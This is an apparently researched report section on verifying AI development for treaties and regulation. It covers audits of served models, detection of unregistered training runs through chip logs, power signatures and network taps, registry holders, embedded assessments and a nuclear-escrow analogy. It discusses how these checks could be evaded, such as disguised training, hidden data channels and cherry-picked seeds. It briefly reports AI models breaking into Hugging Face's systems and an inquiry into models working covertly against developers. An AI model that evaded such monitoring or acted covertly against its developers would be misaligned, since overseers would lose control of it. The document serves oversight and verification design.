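An auditor can't confirm that a model is unchanged just by asking the same question twice and comparing the text, because the same model can give different answers. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model answered one prompt 1,000 times, with random sampling turned off, and gave 80 different answers. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size affects how numbers are rounded in the model's calculations. A rounding difference can change one token, which can then change the rest of the answer.

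Karvonen and colleagues avoid this problem by checking each token separately. To choose the next token, a model gives every candidate i a score ℓᵢ. Common software then adds random noise gᵢ, multiplied by the temperature T, and picks the candidate with the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ

The noise comes from a random seed. An auditor who knows the seed can run the question and the finished answer through the registered model in a single pass and calculate the totals at every position. If the candidate with the highest total is a and the company chose b, the discrepancy is zₐ − z_b. It is zero when the two choices match and usually small when rounding changed the result of a near tie. A different model produces larger discrepancies, which can be seen in the average over many tokens.

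The researchers tested three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. When the company was honest, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The test could distinguish a 4-bit version from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect subtler compression that affected only the model's working memory. On one model, the standard version of the test could not reliably detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 when honest companies used different processors.

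Anyone can use this test on an open model if the company reveals the seed. For a closed model, the auditor would need access to the weights, perhaps in a sealed room. Customers can check an open model without the seed by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the noise. But a dishonest company could run the right model only for those requests.

Cankaya reported in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that inference can be repeated exactly, which removes the need for a tolerance. The developer must record its hardware and software settings, along with the number of requests it processed together at each step. It can then store a hash of a single late intermediate result for each answer, and the auditor recomputes the hash. A few models in the experiments did not give repeatable results, because one piece of software for handling quantized weights added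 numbers in an unpredictable order.

Exact rounding can also expose hidden work. If a developer secretly processed an extra request alongside the reported ones, the larger batch could change the rounding of every answer in it. But in Cankaya's tests, batch size stopped affecting the processing of inputs longer than about 4,000 tokens, and DeepSeek has built software whose results never depend on batch size. Such software makes replay simpler but removes this evidence of hidden requests. Cankaya suggests that rules could require developers to use software whose results vary with batch size.

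The checking is practical. As with training steps, about 3,000 random checks would probably catch a developer that misreports one answer in 1,000. Cankaya estimates that ordinary server processors could imitate the original chips for this purpose. The work would occupy between three and 275 processors for a day, depending on the number and length of the answers, but the overhead of imitation would raise that number at least tenfold.

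### Checking answers without seeing the weights

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents a check that hides the weights from the auditor. The company first publishes a commitment to the full-precision model, which a registry entry could provide. With each answer, it commits to the scores from which it chose the tokens. The auditor sends questions like an ordinary customer and reveals its identity only after receiving the answers. The company must then prove how far its committed scores differ from those of the registered model on the same text. The auditor sees only the distribution of the differences.

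The researchers set the threshold so that, by their estimate, the test would flag fewer than one honest answer in 100,000. When they replaced a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights with one that has 8 billion, the test flagged between 42% and 99% of individual answers, depending on the type of question. When they instead rounded the registered model to 8 bits, it flagged only 1.3% to 10.3%.

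Even a low detection rate is enough to catch cheating over many audited questions. If a company cheats on one request in ten and the test flags 1% of the false answers, each audited question has a one in 1,000 chance of exposing the company. About 3,000 questions then give a 95% chance of at least one flag. Recording the scores slowed the service by 1% at most. Proving an audited answer took 400 to 900 times as long as producing it, but a company would have to prove only a tiny share of its answers. The prototype produced its proofs in a trusted execution environment, so the auditor still had to trust the maker of the chip.

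Guo and colleagues assume that the company wants to save money, cheats on at least a tenth of requests and can't recognise the auditor. These assumptions are sensible for a commercial service, but they don't fit a developer hiding a more capable model. Such a developer might pay extra to use that model for a few important tasks.

### Enforcing a rule that only registered models may run

The approved-list rule in Cankaya's treaty proposal covers internal use as well as public services. Auditors could check a public service by posing as customers and using the methods above. Internal use is harder to check because a developer could give its own researchers a secret model and serve the registered one to everyone else. The auditors' questions would then never reach the secret model.

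The auditor therefore has to sample from a log of everything the developer's machines produce, including answers to staff and to other AI systems. The developer could leave the forbidden answers out of the log, so somebody else has to check that it is complete. The network monitors in Cankaya's treaty draft are meant to do this by recording the traffic in and out of the servers. Computers in the sealed room could then open the relevant commitments, recompute a random sample of the answers, and report only whether each came from an approved model and scaffold.

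The developer must not choose its own random seeds. If it could, it might get an answer from a secret model, then search for seeds that make the approved model produce something similar. The registry could prevent this by having the developer commit to a secret key each morning, before a public random number appears, and calculate every seed from the key, the public random number and the request's sequence number.

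Even with a complete log, checking a sample of answers can only limit the amount of unregistered use. Suppose a developer asked a secret model 100 questions among a billion ordinary ones. An auditor who recomputed 3,200 answers would have about a 0.03% chance of picking one of them. If those 100 answers contained the design of a better training method, the developer might consider the risk worthwhile.

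The rule also needs a definition of deployment. Developers have to run a new model to test it, and to train it with reinforcement learning, so a ban on running anything unapproved would make approval impossible. The registry could separate registered checkpoints, which the developer may run only for training and listed tests, from approved builds, which it may use for other work. Developers would record the purpose and registry entry of each job, and unapproved checkpoints could produce only a limited number of answers. Without these conditions, a developer could use an unapproved model for research for months and call it testing.

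## Finding training runs that were never registered

A developer can train a model that it never registers, even if every entry in its registry passes every check. An auditor who works from the registry has nothing to open or replay for that model. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, pointed out that companies that publish digests of their own training records would not thereby prove that they hadn't also trained undisclosed models.

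Evidence that a registry is complete therefore has to come from outside it. A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips, a lot of electricity and usually hundreds of staff. Inspectors can look for each of these and compare what they find with the registry's entries. Much of this work began with Shavit's proposal, which focuses first on the chips.

### Logging the weights on each chip

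During training, a developer splits a large model's weights across many chips, and each chip keeps one part, called a shard, in memory. Shavit proposes that the chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, should pause the chip's work at random moments, save a copy of the shard and compute its digest. The developer keeps the copy. The firmware stores the digest where only the firmware can write, or sends it to a server that the inspectors trust. A shard contains millions or billions of values, so two different runs would almost never produce the same shard.

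Inspectors then choose chips at random from a list of those the developer owns. They check each chip's serial number, read its digests and look for signs of tampering. They can do this in the data centre, or the developer can remove the storage drives and send the chips to a neutral site. For each digest, the developer must supply a hashed training record that accounts for it, and the two sides test the record by replaying parts of it on computers they both trust.

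A chip's digest would rarely match a registered commitment, because it covers only one shard and may be taken between checkpoints. To check it, an auditor would have to replay the run to the right step and hash the same shard. If no registered run reproduces the digest, the developer has trained something it did not register. An auditor can't tell from one shard whether the run was large or small, so the developer needs a record of every run on a sampled chip. A simple daily entry would be enough to record all the small jobs.

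### How many chips to inspect

Suppose inspectors want to catch any run of more than H operations with probability p. The developer owns C chips, each of which can perform a operations a day. If the run lasts T days, it must occupy at least H/(aT) chips. Each chip logs f digests a day on average, so it has a 1 − e^(−fTₘ) chance of logging at least one in an inspection period of Tₘ days. Shavit calculates that in each period the inspectors must check at least

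s = [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H/(aTC)) · (1 − e^(−fTₘ)))] · (Tₘ/T)

chips. For example, a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations would occupy 314 of NVIDIA's H100 chips for a year at full speed. If the developer owns 100,000 of them, a randomly chosen chip has a 0.31% chance of having taken part. With one digest every ten days on average and a 30-day inspection period, about 95% of the chips involved would have logged something. Each check therefore has about a 0.30% chance of exposing the run, and 771 checks a year give a 90% chance of catching it.

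The table shows Shavit's results for runs of several sizes, with the same settings. Chinchilla, the model in the paper's title, is a DeepMind language model from 2022.

| Run to be caught | Operations | H100s needed for a one-year run | Checks a year among 100,000 chips | Checks a year among 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5.8 × 10²³ | 19 | 13,300 | 1.33 million |
| PaLM | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 82 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
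| Projected model with 280 billion weights | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Projected model with a trillion weights | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |

Larger runs are easier to catch because they use more chips. Catching a run the size of Google's PaLM, which took slightly more computation than pre-training the largest *K2-Horizon* model, would mean checking about 3% of 10 million chips every year. Shavit also considers a worldwide system for catching runs of 10²⁵ operations among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. It would need about 232,000 checks a year, or about 232 inspectors if each can check 1,000 chips a year. That is fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

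The calculation works only if the inspectors' list includes every chip. Shavit suggests that an international group of governments keep a directory of chip owners and track each chip from the factory. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants could make sufficiently advanced chips, so monitoring production may be practical.

### What engineers have built since 2023

Several AI chip makers have built or announced security features such as secure boot, which allows a chip to start only with approved system software. Researchers have built and tested ways to replay samples of a declared run, but logging weights is still only a proposal. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed it as an open problem to locate a model's weights and data on a chip when the developer may have disguised them.

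They also doubt that current chips are secure enough. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's technologies for protected computing. Flaws in the hardware itself usually can't be repaired, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Shavit also acknowledged that the same chips run climate models and other scientific software, and that nobody had a reliable way to tell which chips were training neural networks. Some chips would therefore need an exemption, and the guarantee would cover only the chips that the developer allowed inspectors to monitor. Because of these difficulties, much of the later work tries to infer what the chips are doing from the outside.

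### Adding up the declared runs

In compute accounting, inspectors compare the work a developer has declared with the work its chips could have done. The goal, according to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, is for the developer to show that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation.

A data centre with 10,000 chips provides 21.6 million chip-hours over 90 days. Suppose that registered runs, customer services and idle time account for 20 million of them. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the remaining 1.6 million chip-hours are enough for about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly more than the pre-training of the largest *K2-Horizon* model required. Honest developers would therefore have a good reason to register abandoned branches, because they would otherwise have to explain the unaccounted-for hours.

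Replay can show that the declared runs took place, but inspectors also need to know whether those runs needed all the time the developer attributes to them. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the highest utilisation the developer could have achieved. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into the model's own calculations, and around 50% is common for training. Small errors in this estimate matter. If inspectors assume 40% and the developer reaches 45%, 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second would have 3.9 × 10²⁴ operations to spare after 90 days.

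Inspectors could instead estimate the total number of operations from the electricity the chips use:

operations = ∫ P(t) · E(t) dt

Here P is the power and E is the number of operations per unit of energy. P is fairly easy to measure, but E depends on the type of calculation, the clock speed, the cooling and the wear on the chip. Training software also often repeats calculations to save memory, so the chips perform more operations than the model requires. Baker and colleagues conclude that such methods are most useful when a small share of undeclared computing would not be a major concern.

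### Recognising training from its power use

The pattern of power use may reveal more than the total. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The detection software learned only from declared work, in this case inference and idle time, yet it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. When run continuously, it caught all 188 hidden episodes of training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

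These results are excellent for one chip running a small model, but at the same rate 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Kimpson did not test the detector against an operator who adapted to it. The method also depends on an honest and complete recording of the declared work. When the recording left out idle time, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the chip's idle time, which inspectors would quickly notice. But a corrupted recording can make the monitor miss training without raising any alarm, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording closely.

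The declared work included no training, so the experiment is most relevant to data centres that the developer has declared for inference only. Where a developer trains registered models, an unregistered run may look much like a registered one.

Inspectors might also be able to detect training with one power meter for a whole site. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, rely on the chips in a large training run working in step. About once a second, the chips switch between calculating, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less. This rhythm drifts as machines slow down or heat up, so the researchers track it with a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy.

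In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Only one of eight disguises defeated it, hiding up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but over a whole day the method still caught at least 87% of the runs disguised this way. In small training experiments, this disguise also required roughly two to four times as much computation to reach the same result. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre, so the detection rates depend on how realistic their simulations are.

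*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that power monitoring alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modelling. Kimpson and colleagues concede part of this, since their method responds to any load with a similar rhythm. A power-meter alarm is a good reason to inspect a site but does not prove that anyone trained a model there.

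### Recording everything that enters and leaves

Cankaya's draft for AI treaties relies mainly on network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable. Inspectors would place one on every link between a group of servers and the outside world. Each tap hashes the traffic in small batches, without interpreting it, and sends only the digests to the other state. An optical splitter gives the developer a copy of what the tap sends. The developer compares this with digests calculated from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap has sent nothing else.

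Both sides store the digests and record when they arrived. The developer keeps the traffic and writes a manifest stating which digests belong to which file, request or answer. The taps therefore produce commitments whether or not the developer wants to make them, which a registry of submitted entries cannot do.

Cankaya wants declared work to explain almost all outgoing traffic. Computers in the sealed auditing room would try to reproduce a sample of it. Outgoing data that they cannot reproduce might come from an undeclared run. But the links also carry file transfers, maintenance sessions and messages that coordinate the servers, and Cankaya does not settle how much of this the computers could reproduce.

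For training, the monitored group might have to include every server in the run. Inspectors could instead tap the internal network, but it carries so much data that they would probably have to sample it at random.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a more detailed design. Besides hashing the traffic, the device replaces certain values in each packet's header with random numbers that the two sides generate together, and re-times the packets. This removes some of the places where a sender could hide a message. The researchers estimate that a small team of engineers would need a few months and comparatively cheap parts to build a demonstration device.

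Taps on the outside links are meant to keep the results of a hidden run from leaving the building. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that the taps do not directly prevent the run itself. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to hold hidden channels below a few kilobits per second than to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, the 758 GB of weights in the largest *K2-Horizon* model would take about 190 years to send out, while a page of text would take less than a minute. The taps would therefore be far better at preventing someone from smuggling out a model than a research finding.

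Cankaya also describes an optional check on memory. An inspector's device fills the servers' memory with random data and then requests randomly chosen pieces of it under a tight deadline. If the answers are correct and arrive in time, the memory has no room left for an undeclared model. Filling the working memory of a few hundred chips and their servers would take tens of minutes. Experiments are at an early stage.

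### The six layers of Baker and colleagues

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks: checking that developers describe their declared work accurately, that this work follows the rules, that no undeclared work happens in known data centres, and that nobody has a large hidden data centre. A registry with audited entries helps with the first two tasks but not the last two. Someone who wanted to cheat would exploit whichever task inspectors perform worst, so even excellent audits of registered models cannot make up for this gap.

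The researchers then describe six sets of methods, which they call layers. Each could in principle perform all four tasks, so using several together would provide backup.

| Layer | What inspectors would rely on | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Basic features exist, but a capable state could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Digests or samples of the data that chips and servers exchange | Designs exist; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
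| Analog sensors | Power and other physical measurements, combined with replay | Early experiments; several problems unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who report violations | Usable now |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff tell inspectors | Usable now |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted communications and hacking | Already in use by states |

The methods that rely on people are ready to use because they need no new hardware. They also suit the search for unregistered runs because large AI projects involve many potential witnesses. Published contributor lists name 287 people for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini.

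Baker and colleagues suggest that a developer regularly send relevant employees to a building that the inspectors control, with visits of equal length so that nobody could identify a whistleblower. There, under supervision, employees could look at the declarations about their own work and say whether anything was wrong. This would suit a registry well, because an engineer who had worked on a run for three months would know if it was missing and could say so without understanding the cryptography or revealing the model.

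It is hard to say how reliable these methods would be. A government could restrict a secret project to a small, loyal and closely watched group. As AI systems take over more engineering work, fewer people will know about each run.

The three technical layers were not ready in 2025, when Baker and colleagues judged that states could probably get around them until research progressed substantially. The power experiments and network design from 2026 are useful steps, but they are not yet a tested system.

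### Inspections while the technology matures

Governments could begin before the technology is ready if they allowed inspectors more access. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspections can often substitute for immature technical methods. Inspectors could visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that nobody removes any. Later, chips might report their own locations, but only if engineers can protect the secret keys inside them.

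Inspectors could also limit what a data centre can do. For example, they could let 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. The outside link would be fast enough to deliver text to customers but too slow for the group to take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors could enforce this by making minor modifications to existing equipment, without seeing any code.

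Scher and Thiergart recommend putting more effort into tracking chips than into searching for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced chips, while a hidden building may be hard to find. Developers are also getting better at distributed training, which spreads one run over several sites, so inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

Inspections require a government to accept foreign inspectors in some of its most sensitive buildings. They would be easier to arrange if only a few countries had large numbers of AI chips, because fewer governments would have to agree.

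### Runs that would still go undetected

Meters, taps and chip inspections only work at known data centres. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and that governments might be unable to locate some of them. Satellite images can reveal some data centres, and infrared images can reveal some by their heat, but Baker and colleagues treat both as a supplement because a determined state could avoid detection. Tracking new chips from the factory would gradually reduce the problem as older, untracked chips became less useful.

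Small runs would also escape detection. Baker and colleagues designed their system for work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. Shavit likewise excludes small models and the fine-tuning of existing ones, but acknowledges that both can cause serious harm. Monitoring every run would mean monitoring people's personal computers, which Shavit considers unacceptable.

Any compute threshold, including one set by law, will also cover less over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation. Baker and colleagues doubt that verification can indefinitely prevent violations at a fixed level of ability. They see its role as monitoring the most advanced models, so that society has time to prepare before others can build similar ones.

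Distillation from a registered model could shorten that time. The new run does not repeat the computation used to train the teacher, so it may be too small for chip inspections or compute accounting to detect. The teacher's registry entry, even if accurate, will not show that the new model exists.

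## Who holds the registry and when an entry is opened

When a developer registers a training run, an outside body has to receive the commitments, keep them for years and occasionally make the developer open one. Because this body never handles the files, it mainly needs independence from developers and the power to make them open an entry. Technical skill and strong security matter more for the auditor, who works with the opened files and can belong to a different organisation.

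### Four possible holders

| Holder | Independence | Technical ability | Security | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI institute | Independent of companies, but not of its own government | Can test models, but competes with developers for staff | Can use the state's own protection | Strong at home if the law backs it, none abroad |
| International body | Good, if no member controls it | Would take years to build | Must employ staff from rival states | Depends on its members to impose penalties |
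| Private assessor | Weak if the developer chooses and pays it | Probably the best at present | Its staff may later work for competitors | Can publish its findings or walk away |
| Several parties with copies | No single party can change the record | Keeping copies takes little skill | Losing one copy does little harm | Depends on an agreed rule for openings |

A national institute is the natural holder under a domestic law, because a regulator can fine a company that refuses to open an entry. A national institute alone would not be enough for a treaty, because China would be unlikely to leave the only record of American models with an American institute.

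An international body avoids this problem but may be unable to punish a powerful member. The International Atomic Energy Agency can report a state to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. An AI registry modelled on the agency would depend on other states to react to a violation.

The simplest arrangement for rival states is for each to keep a full copy of the other's commitments, with a third copy held elsewhere. Cankaya's draft rule specifies "at least one" governing body, which allows this. Outside witnesses can confirm that every holder has the same list. If the developer signs each entry, no holder can forge one, and the developer cannot deny having made it.

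### What outside assessors can see now

Recent agreements with private assessors are the best evidence of what developers will show outsiders. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes arrangements in which assessors typically work in a developer's offices with access comparable to an employee's. In the first such assessment, in March 2026, one employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents.

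In October, Anthropic agreed to much wider access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question these redactions without revealing the withheld information. METR still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

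The last exclusion would be a problem for a registry, because an auditor cannot replay a training step without the code that defines the model. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reported that Anthropic fears leaks because the assessors may also work for other companies. Anthropic generally tries to share the architecture when the stakes justify it, after internal approval. So even the most open of these agreements would allow a replay only with the company's permission.

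On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quoted the company's list of what assessors may receive, which includes checkpoints, source code and training data. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that METR will sample checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining, among other things, whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developer. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

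Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce accepts no payment. It can say publicly which requests OpenAI refused, but it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says this is not the "employee-like" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

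Critics focused on that gap. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx, who pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argued that an independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what assessors examine.

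A registry would help with part of this problem. If OpenAI had registered every checkpoint during its reinforcement learning run, METR could choose from the complete list and confirm that each file was the original. METR could not learn from the registry why engineers had changed the data halfway through, so assessors would still need to talk to staff.

Publication terms depend on what each assessor can negotiate. Reuters reported in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that, after an earlier pilot, METR and Redwood Research gave OpenAI a 61-page report but published only a broad summary and could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted. There is also no settled system for paying independent evaluators, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent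 evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture but maintains that pooled or government funding would be better.

Private assessors are better suited to auditing entries than to holding the registry, because they have the skills but cannot compel anyone. Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessors take serious unresolved concerns to the developer's board and, if that fails, to a government body.

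### Keeping the holder's power in check

A holder that could open any entry at will would have a lot of power over the industry. A government could order repeated openings to punish a company that had criticised it, or to help a favoured company by learning a rival's methods. To make such abuse harder, one body could keep the record, a separate panel could approve unusual openings, and independent auditors could examine the files.

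The registry holder is a poor target for thieves because the developers keep the files. The risk of theft is greater wherever auditors open the files, and a site shared by many developers would be riskier than a separate room at each developer. Charnock and colleagues also suggest supervising assessors, limiting what they take away, and requiring a cooling-off period in their contracts.

### A nuclear declaration that opens in stages

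Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem. In talks with North Korea, the United States wanted a complete list of nuclear sites and weapons. North Korea feared that the list would become a set of targets if the talks collapsed. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposed that North Korea commit to the whole list at the outset and reveal it one site at a time.

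Their commitment is the root of a Merkle tree built over a map. They cover the country with a grid whose points are one minute of latitude or longitude apart, a little over a mile in one direction and a little under in the other. This gives

7 × 60 × 6 × 60 = 151,200 points

Each point has its own leaf. To find the leaf, an inspector writes the point's two grid numbers in binary and joins them, which gives an 18-digit path down from the root. Philippe and colleagues expected only 100 to 200 sites, so nearly every leaf is a commitment that its point has no site. Outsiders cannot tell the empty leaves from the others, so the number of sites stays secret. Opening one point takes 18 digests, or 576 bytes with 256-bit digests, and reveals nothing about any other point.

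Each site's entry has layers that North Korea can open at different times:

m₀ = (r₁, r₂, type of site, location, status, H(m₁))

m₁ = (numbers of warheads and missiles, amounts of uranium and plutonium)

Here r₁ is North Korea's own random number, which acts as a salt. The inspectors supply r₂, which proves that North Korea made the commitment after receiving r₂. North Korea could open m₀ early in the talks and m₁ shortly before an inspection. The second layer needs its own salt because the number of warheads is easy to guess.

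In the first phase, North Korea would stop producing weapons material and agree not to move anything between sites, while satellites watched for movement. Inspectors would then visit sites one by one, compare what they found with the opened entries, and tag the weapons. Choosing the sites at random would give them more confidence, but North Korea might prefer to start with sites already known. Either way, North Korea could open more sites as the other side made concessions.

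If American intelligence suspected an undeclared site, the United States would name its coordinates and North Korea would open the leaf for that location. If the leaf showed a declared site, the inspection could wait, but if it was empty, inspectors would have to visit immediately. North Korea would therefore have a reason to declare everything at the start, because it could not add a site after being asked about it.

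### Tracking individual warheads

A declaration of this kind describes a stockpile at one moment. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) presents a way to track each warhead through its life. Past treaties between the United States and Russia mostly counted missiles and bombers, which are easier to observe. They left out shorter-range nuclear weapons, for which the US government estimates Russia has 1,000 to 2,000 warheads.

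Under this protocol, each warhead has a "passport", a chain of commitments that grows whenever someone moves, inspects or dismantles the warhead. With each new commitment, the owner supplies a short zero-knowledge proof that the change followed the treaty's rules, for example that the warhead did not go to a forbidden location. The other side can periodically challenge the owner to open selected past commitments. The protocol combines an American and a Russian family of hash functions, so neither country has to rely on the other's standard.

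The proofs show only that the entries follow the rules, so a state could still enter false information. Perry relies on the databases that the two governments already use to manage their own warheads. A state that kept a false second database might lose track of real weapons, and foreign intelligence might notice the inconsistencies. The protocol's developers showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

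### How far the comparison goes

Much of this applies to AI. A developer could commit to its records before the parties had settled a treaty, and open them as trust grew. A model's history, which records the parent of each checkpoint, resembles a warhead's passport. Losing track of a checkpoint is less serious than losing track of a warhead, but developers also need accurate records to recover from crashes and trace faults, so keeping a second, false set would be a burden for them too.

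The biggest difference between checkpoints and warheads is that checkpoints can be copied freely. An inspector who tags a warhead knows where it is, but a checkpoint can exist in any number of identical copies, and opening one shows nothing about the rest. Satellites can watch for trucks leaving a weapons site, but they can't see weights leaving a building through a cable. Disclosure is also riskier, because a rival who sees a model's weights has the model, while learning where a warhead is stored doesn't give a rival the warhead. An AI registry should therefore release the results of checks on files wherever possible and keep the files hidden.

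Models also change much faster than warheads. Perry's protocol allows for several updates a day, but a training run can change the weights every few seconds. A model can branch into several versions or merge with others, whereas a warhead remains one object.

An AI registry also has no equivalent of the map. Every possible weapons site has coordinates, so an inspector who suspects a site knows which leaf to ask for, but nobody can list every possible training run. The closest substitute might be a list of chips. A registry could have a leaf for each chip on each day, committing either to the job the chip ran or to its being idle. For 100,000 chips, a year would take 36.5 million leaves, and each proof would need 26 digests, or 832 bytes. An inspector with a tip about one building in March could ask for the leaves of some of its chips, but only if the inspector knew those chips existed.

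### Opening an entry

An AI registry could adopt the layers from the nuclear escrow. The developer would register H(m₀), where

m₀ = (salt₀, entry number, parent entry, H(m₁))

m₁ = (salt₁, computation used, summary of the data, purpose, H(m₂))

m₂ = (salt₂, Merkle roots of the training state, data and code)

The developer could then answer simple questions without exposing any files.

| Stage | What the developer opens | Who sees it | Reason to go further |
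|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | m₀ | The holder and whoever asked | The entry's place in the run is unclear, or a random draw requires a full check |
| 2 | m₁ | The auditor | The description conflicts with other evidence, or a random draw requires a full check |
| 3 | m₂ and the files | Only the computers in the sealed auditing room, which release a short verdict | The files break a rule, or a replay gives a different result |
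| 4 | The disputed passages or calculations | Named auditors from both sides, on the developer's site | The auditors cannot agree on the cause |

Most openings should come from random draws on fixed dates. Developers would accept the draws when they joined the scheme, so nobody would have to make an accusation or approve each draw. Serious incidents should also trigger openings. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, METR and Redwood Research spent six days on site, but Charnock and colleagues note that the two groups could not query the model involved. A registry's rules could require the developer to open that model's entries and keep it available for tests. Developers may also want to open their own entries, for example to answer a charge of copying.

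A challenge based only on suspicion needs tighter control because the challenger may be looking for secrets. A panel could decide by majority vote whether to allow it, with neither the accuser nor the accused voting. Each party could also have a few challenges a year that need no approval, since a powerful state's allies might otherwise vote to block challenges against it.

Cankaya counts it as an outright failure if the developer cannot produce a file that matches its commitment. A softer rule would encourage developers to lose files that might incriminate them. Honest developers can protect themselves by keeping two copies in different places. If a disk fails, they can also use the Merkle tree to show how much of the file is intact. When all but one of the about 772,000 blocks in an 810 GB checkpoint still match, a disk fault is the likely explanation. Auditors should be less forgiving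 about training data, because the damaged block could have held forbidden documents.

The holder could make draws more frequent after a first failure and, after a second, take the model off the approved list until the developer explained the loss. Files that the developer deleted under a recorded legal duty would need a separate rule.

### What unopened commitments reveal

Even if nobody opens an entry, the timing of commitments can show when a developer is training and how quickly. If the developer registers a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and the gap between entries falls from six hours to three, it has probably doubled the computing power behind the run. A rival who could guess the model's size and batch size could estimate the number of chips. One step of the largest *K2-Horizon* model took about 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, so 1,000 steps in three hours would take about 1,100 chips, each doing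 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

Other details also leak. A visible parent number shows that a run went back to an earlier checkpoint, which suggests that something went wrong. A final seal reveals that a release is coming, and the length of a membership proof shows roughly how many blocks a file has.

A developer can largely hide the timing and number of its registry entries by sending the holder one Merkle root a day, including on days when it trains nothing. Each day's tree could have 1,024 leaves, with commitments to empty values in the unused ones. If the developer needed more room, a leaf could contain the root of another tree. The holder would then receive one 32-byte root a day from every developer.

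The disadvantage is less exact dates. An auditor who suspected extra training between two checkpoints would know the day each arrived but not the hour. That seems acceptable for the large runs of most interest, which last weeks or months.

The holder should record the arrival times itself. Cankaya makes the same choice for network monitors, because a hostile device could hide a message in the last digits of its timestamps. The developer can also learn from a challenge which run the auditor suspects. The auditor can disguise such challenges by mixing them with the random draws.

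### Whether the threat of an opening deters cheating

In symbols, the deterrence rule that Cankaya borrows from cryptography is that cheating does not pay if

q · L > G

where q is the chance of detection, L is the loss from getting caught, and G is the expected gain. The rule comes from research by Aumann and Lindell on covert adversaries, who will cheat only if they expect to stay hidden. An open attacker can keep trying after a failure, but a covert one cannot afford to fail even once. Inspectors can therefore combine several imperfect checks. Three independent checks that detect cheating 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would together detect it about half the time:

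1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.50

Real checks may not be independent. A state could build a replica of the inspection system and practise until it found a flaw that defeated several checks at once. Cankaya acknowledges this but replies that the state would still have to get past every layer at the same time, on every attempt. This argument is stronger if the layers use different equipment and software.

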